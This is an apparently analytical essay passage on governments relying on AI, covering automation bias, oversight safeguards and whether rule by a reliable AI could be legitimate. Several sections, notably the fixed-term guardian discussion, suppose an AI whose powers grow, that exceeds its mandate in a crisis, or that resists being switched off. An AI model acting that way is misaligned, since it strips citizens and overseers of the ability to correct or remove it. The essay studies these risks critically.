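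So far, the Albanian government has exaggerated AI's control over decisions that people still make. Officials can use a supposedly incorruptible machine to deflect questions about themselves, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment. If Diella starts overseeing bids, the people who choose its data and write its instructions could still favour a company, and losing bidders might find the favouritism harder to prove.

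### A county where staff caught the software's mistakes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The software searches government records and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Staff also know what the caller said and can look through the family's records themselves. For the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

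A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done. The scores influenced staff, but staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

Staff in Allegheny kept control in a stronger sense than staff in an office that simply ignores its software, because they used the advice and still resisted some of its errors. However, many of them had learned the job before the software arrived, and the software was a fairly simple statistical model. A modern AI system that wrote a fluent explanation for a wrong score might have been harder to resist.

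### Conditions for keeping control

The most common safeguard is a legal power to overrule the AI. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let human overseers do this and to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the second requirement. Polish job centre staff had the power to overrule but hardly used it, and doctors trained in AI still followed bad advice. The Allegheny staff had grounds to disagree with the software because they had information it lacked. A power to overrule probably works best when officials also have such information, enough time, and managers who do not punish them for overruling the AI.

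Overruling an AI does not always improve a decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites studies in which asylum seekers' chances varied enormously from one judge to another, even though courts assigned the cases at random. An office should therefore record what happens when officials accept the AI's advice and when they reject it, so that it can tell useful judgement from stubbornness.

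Warnings about particular answers are better supported by evidence than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, and a red, amber or green light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points. This safeguard makes people depend on more AI models, and it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

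To keep their skills, officials could decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would give them practice and show how well they performed without help. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests that a short period with AI need not destroy skill, but it did not test whether regular practice protects skill over many years. An office could also plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many its staff catch, as airports do when they test security screeners with images of fake weapons. This would show whether staff had become careless in their checking, which a test before launch could not.

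Publishing the reasons for a decision gives citizens something to challenge in court. It does less to help the official making the decision, because a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely less blindly on AI when it points them to evidence they can check, so their assistant quotes the original court documents. A government that publishes reasons should therefore include the evidence and not assume that an AI's account of its reasoning is accurate.

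Expiry dates would force lawmakers to decide again whether to keep using a system. There is little evidence on how well they work for AI, and the record in other areas is mixed. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 American surveillance powers an expiry date, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the others, which had allowed the bulk collection of phone records, lapsed in 2020. An expiry date on a benefits office's AI would give lawmakers a real choice only if enough staff could still decide claims without it. Otherwise they would have to renew the system or stop paying people.

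## Whether rule by a reliable AI would be legitimate

A country that can no longer pay benefits without AI has lost control of some decisions, but those decisions may be better. Suppose an AI is aligned with what is good for people, keeps crime and poverty low, and treats like cases alike. The only objections to its rule would be practical ones about building a safe system, unless the country still lacks something, in which case even a perfect system would need further justification.

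### Judging governments by their results

On the instrumental view, the right government is whichever one produces the best results over time. The American philosopher Richard Arneson defended this view in a 2003 article, *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*. He stresses that a vote is a share of power over other people, as when a voter who helps to ban a drug limits what strangers may do. Arneson holds that nobody has a basic right to such power, so people should have it only where this leads to better results. He thinks democracy usually meets this condition in modern societies. But on this view, if an AI reliably did better, people who lost the right to vote would have no complaint.

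The view does not support rule by every capable AI, because the risk of a failed handover and the unhappiness of people who hate living under a machine count against such rule.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, objects that an instrumentalist, who cares only about outcomes, could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He admits that the instrumentalist can reply by counting the witnesses' suffering as a bad outcome. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a harder problem. Results can justify a ruler only if somebody else can check them, and the checkers need measures, such as life expectancy or reported happiness. A far more intelligent AI might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about, in which case the checkers would have to rely on the AI's assessment of its own rule.

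An instrumentalist can answer that the AI would be legitimate even if nobody could prove it. This position is consistent, but it gives citizens little reason to obey the AI.

### The older dispute over rule by experts

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether those who know best should rule, an arrangement they now call epistocracy. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, grants that some people know better than others what governments should do, but denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). A doctor may know that a patient should exercise, but cannot order the patient to. Estlund argues that a claim to rule must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Some could reasonably doubt that economists or university graduates would rule well, because educated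 people might share biases that nobody has detected.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), that majorities also boss people around, and do so without knowing better. He argued that a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities are bosses, and said that some bosses can answer his question satisfactorily. Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard rules out too much, because reasonable people can also object to democracy and every other plausible system.

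The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that ignorant and irrational voters should not have power over others, which differs from the claim that experts deserve power. His argument might disqualify many voters, but it would not by itself justify replacing them with an AI.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by human experts do not apply to rule by AI. For example, testers can change the name or postcode in a million files to see whether an AI's decisions change, which nobody can do with a panel of human experts. But such tests would not reveal a bias in the aims the AI's makers had chosen.

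The key idea about equality in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019) is symmetrical subjection, which means that nobody has legal power over another person unless that person has the same power over them. Giving graduates two votes each would break this symmetry. An AI that no person controlled would preserve it among people, since all would be equally subject to the AI, but none of them would have any power over it.

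Estlund also considers when a difference in competence could justify unequal power. Adults may overrule young children partly because adults know more and partly because children choose badly enough to need overruling. Being wiser is not enough, since a brilliant person has no right to run a reasonably competent neighbour's life. Justifying rule by a superintelligence would therefore require showing that people govern badly, as well as that it would govern better. People who hold the substitution view believe they can show this for nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. It would be much harder to show for school curricula or town planning.

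Viehoff (2016) also rejects expert rule, arguing in *Authority and Expertise* that following an expert helps people only if they can recognise the expert more reliably than they can solve the problem themselves. Citizens who disagree about politics usually disagree about who the experts are. AI could partly meet this condition, because anyone can check a public record of forecasts about inflation or disease, but no such record shows how much economic growth a country should give up for cleaner air. Viehoff accepts that experts may hold an office whose authority comes from something other than their expertise. A parliament could give an AI such an office, but the duty to obey it would come from the parliament's law, not from the AI's intelligence.

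*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, also offers an instrumental reply to rule by experts, which is that some policies may be available under one decision procedure but not another. Suppose citizens would accept petrol rationing from their own parliament but would riot if a machine imposed it. The parliament might then choose only the third-best of its options and still do better than an AI that chose the best of the few policies people would tolerate from it.

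### Self-government as a good in itself

Other philosophers think people lose something under AI rule even if the results are better. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives two reasons: people subject to power can still be equals if they jointly authorise and limit it, and they can also shape their shared life by their own values. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A good AI's advice, unlike a horoscope's, is right for a reason, but people who followed it without knowing that reason would be in a similar position.

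Donahue himself objects that rule by experts, human or artificial, gives a people too little chance to build a record of moral achievement. For example, Britain's parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, after decades of petitions and boycotts. If an AI had ordered abolition, the British public would have earned little credit.

But enslaved people would surely have preferred to be freed by a machine in 1783. The chance to achieve something is a poor reason to let others go on suffering, so Donahue's argument is stronger when the people who decide also suffer most of the harm from bad decisions.

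Critics also doubt that citizens of a democracy rule themselves. One vote among 50 million almost never changes the result, and the losing side has to obey laws it opposed. Estlund notes that a right to be subject only to one's own will would also be a right against democracy. Defenders of self-government can accept this, since they value an equal share in a joint decision. That share has real value, but it is hard to say how many lives would be too many to lose for it.

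### Reasons that people can understand

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. No machine has to seize power. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
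3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less, but workers cannot find anything without the software. He fears the same dependence in government. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it does this. But he doubts that resisting such programs would be right, since they could catch evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and might be less biased than officials. He is fairly pessimistic about having both good results and public understanding.

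Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to tell whether the right people are using power under the right rules. This does not require understanding a model's inner workings. His example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people demands to repay benefits. The program averaged a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so to owe money. People could see that this rule was wrong without reading the code, but only after someone had revealed the rule.

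One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in randomised trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. An aligned AI would, by assumption, share people's interests, but testing its decisions would still be difficult. With only one Earth, nobody can run a randomised trial of a global treaty.

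Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity is not wrong in itself. Opacity makes human rule illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public, and algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the same way. This objection gives the case for AI rule only limited support, because the people who installed the AI would still have duties to the public.

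Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might fix the first problem but not the second. He adds that an AI limited to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage, but that goes too far, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An AI might search millions of possible treaties and then defend one with reasons any diplomat could check. People would still have to trust that it had not passed over a treaty they would have preferred.

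### At the mercy of a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, someone is dominated when another person has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because the master could interfere. By this standard, an AI that nobody could overrule would dominate everyone, even if it were benevolent.

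Lazar rejects this standard because nobody can remove every possibility of interference. For example, a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on one household. He thinks liberty requires a low risk of wrongful interference, and a reliable AI could offer a lower risk than any human government. Pettit's defenders can answer that laws and courts give the household some control over its neighbours, while people ruled by the AI would have no control over it.

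An AI could also dominate people without holding office. Pettit's usual remedy is to reform institutions, but Rost points out that this fails when the power comes from a gap in ability. A superintelligence that could take over at any time would dominate people even if its only job was answering their questions. The objection therefore applies to building such a system at all, unless people can reliably stop it.

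### Judgement without practice

John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) anticipated Vallor's point about losing practice in moral judgement. Mill argued that if a perfectly good despot ran everything, people would become passive, since few think hard about matters they cannot affect. He wanted citizens to serve on juries and in local offices, partly because this would teach them to consider interests other than their own.

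Evidence for this is limited. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had seldom voted became somewhat more likely to vote after reaching a verdict on a criminal jury. This suggests that taking part encourages people to take part again, but it does not show that their judgment improves. The studies of doctors and pilots who rely on automation concern professional skills, and most voters never had comparable skills in politics.

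An AI ruler could also leave people some decisions for practice, such as how to run schools and parks. That might preserve their ordinary judgement, but it would not prepare anyone to take over defence or disease control, where people would most need to notice if the AI was going wrong.

### When the alternative is extinction

If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in two years and only an AI could organise the defence, very few people would insist on a parliamentary vote for each step. Extinction would also end self-government. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can justify power that nobody properly authorised, but only if people cannot achieve something comparable by less objectionable means. Even then, he thinks the arrangement would be regrettable in some respect.

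Most real dangers are uncertain, which makes the trade harder. Ord's figures imply a 7.4% chance of an existential catastrophe from sources other than AI over a century. Suppose permanent AI rule would cut this to 1%. Someone considering only that century should accept AI rule if they thought a future without self-government would be at least 94% as good as one with it. Over ten such centuries, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe would be about 46% without AI rule and 90% with it, so the same person should accept AI rule even if the future under it were only 51% as good.

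This calculation treats permanent AI rule as the only remedy. If better vaccines and arms control could also reduce the risk to 1%, Lazar's condition would rule out the AI. The calculation also leaves out the risk of handing power to the AI. The case for self-government is weakest when a danger is near, almost certain and has no other remedy, but very few of the dangers in this debate meet all three conditions.

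Power granted for an emergency should end when the emergency does. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis. He won in sixteen days and resigned, though the law allowed him six months. The limits later failed. Sulla became dictator without a fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar dictator for life in 44 BC. According to Rost, the early dictatorships succeeded because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among them and would suffer if he broke the rules. A superintelligence would differ in all three ways.

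### A guardian with a fixed term

A proposal much narrower than Goertzel's AI Nanny would let an AI guard against one danger for a fixed term. Suppose governments put an AI in charge of stopping engineered pandemics for ten years. It could block orders for dangerous DNA and close laboratories, but elected governments would decide everything else. They could dismiss it at any time, and its powers would expire unless they renewed them.

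Rost tests a superintelligence under roughly these terms and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He finds serious failures on four of his six criteria. People could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its decisions, its powers would tend to grow, and everyone would depend on a single system. The growth could happen in several ways:

- Parliaments, impressed by its record, vote to give it hospitals and borders as well.
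- A crisis leads it to exceed its powers, and governments approve afterwards because it worked.
- The limits are vague, since almost anything can affect a pandemic, including farming, travel and schools.

Delegating to a superintelligence would be worse than ordinary delegation, such as to a central bank. Most citizens cannot follow a central bank's decisions either, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligence, all of them would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the decision-maker's work.

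An instrumentalist could object that an AI ruler was bound to fail Rost's criteria because they come from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria.

People would need to know when to take back the grant. If the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic were 1%, even a useless guardian would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A voter who initially thought the guardian was equally likely to be perfect or useless would, after those ten years, be only about 53% confident that it was perfect. Inspectors could learn much more by secretly placing harmless orders that looked dangerous and counting how many the guardian blocked.

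They would also need to be able to switch the AI off without it resisting. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this for a system far more capable than its overseers. They would need people who could do its work, which a country could ensure by running the service without the AI for a few weeks each year. They would also need the confidence to overrule it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that permission to rule would become unconditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent.

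These problems are much smaller for an AI that is good at only one task, so limited delegation works best for tasks that least need superintelligence. For example, software could be excellent at screening DNA orders without being able to outwit a government, and health officials could check its decisions.

### Who could agree on humanity's behalf

An AI that guards against pandemics would have power over people everywhere, including billions with no vote in the countries that built it and no shares in the company that trained it. If legitimacy required each person's consent, neither an AI nor any government could be legitimate. Estlund observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people never consented to the government they live under.

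The existing candidates to speak for humanity all have defects. The staff of an AI company are an elite in the sense that Cremer and Kemp take from Landemore, a decision-making group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The UN General Assembly represents states, many of which do not hold free elections, and two-thirds of its members can pass an important resolution while representing only about 8% of the world's people. Campaigners do not speak for humanity either. Rost reports that a statement by the Future of Life Institute on preventing uncontrolled superintelligence had over 133,000 signatures, or about one person in 60,000.

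A lottery would be more representative. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, to discuss climate change. A larger assembly could hear experts and decide the terms on which it would accept an AI guardian. But nobody would have authorised its members to bind everyone else, so national parliaments, or voters in referendums, would still have to approve its decision. Even then, people in dictatorships would have no reliable way to refuse.

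Choosing the AI's values raises the same problem even if the AI never holds office. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what would be wrong with letting experts choose those values. The most promising answer they find is that the experts would be illegitimately coercing the AI's users. This favours a democratic choice only if the values do coerce users and a public vote could justify the coercion in a way that experts could not. An AI that closes laboratories plainly coerces people, but a chatbot that refuses a request may not, since the user can often try another.

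Children and future generations cannot consent to rule by an AI. The best substitute for their consent is to leave them able to change the arrangement, which is another reason to prefer a grant of authority that expires.

### What polls can and cannot show

Some voters say they would welcome AI in government. In 2019, IE University in Madrid found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI with access to their data. Among European respondents, 51% were in favour.

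| Country | Majority in 2021 | Size of majority |
|---|---|---|
| China | For | 75% |
| Spain | For | 66% |
| Italy | For | 59% |
| Estonia | For | 56% |
| Germany | Against | 54% |
| Netherlands | Against | 56% |
| United States | Against | 60% |
| United Kingdom | Against | 69% |

With about 250 people polled per country, each figure could easily be wrong by six points, so Germany may have been evenly divided. The 2021 poll also predates ChatGPT, and people may answer differently now that so many use AI. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so the rise from a quarter to a half does not show that people changed their minds. Giving an AI some seats is a milder idea than letting it run the country.

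Some respondents may only have wanted to say they disliked politicians. A pollster could check by asking whether they would also give the seats to judges or to citizens chosen by lot.

Even a large and careful poll would not make AI rule legitimate. Lazar compares authorising a ruler to giving consent, which counts for little unless people know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw it. These respondents did not know who would build the AI, what aims it would have or how anyone could remove it, and they had not debated the idea. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that even if an AI could correctly work out what citizens think, nothing would ensure that they had formed those opinions in informed debate with one another.

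A poll also cannot determine whose majority should count. If 51% of Europeans could put an AI in every parliament, they would impose it on Britain, where 69% opposed it. If voters approved AI rule that could not be reversed, they would be deciding for people who could never vote on it. An instrumentalist would add that public disapproval does not settle whether AI rule is legitimate either, although a government that most people reject will find it harder to get good results.
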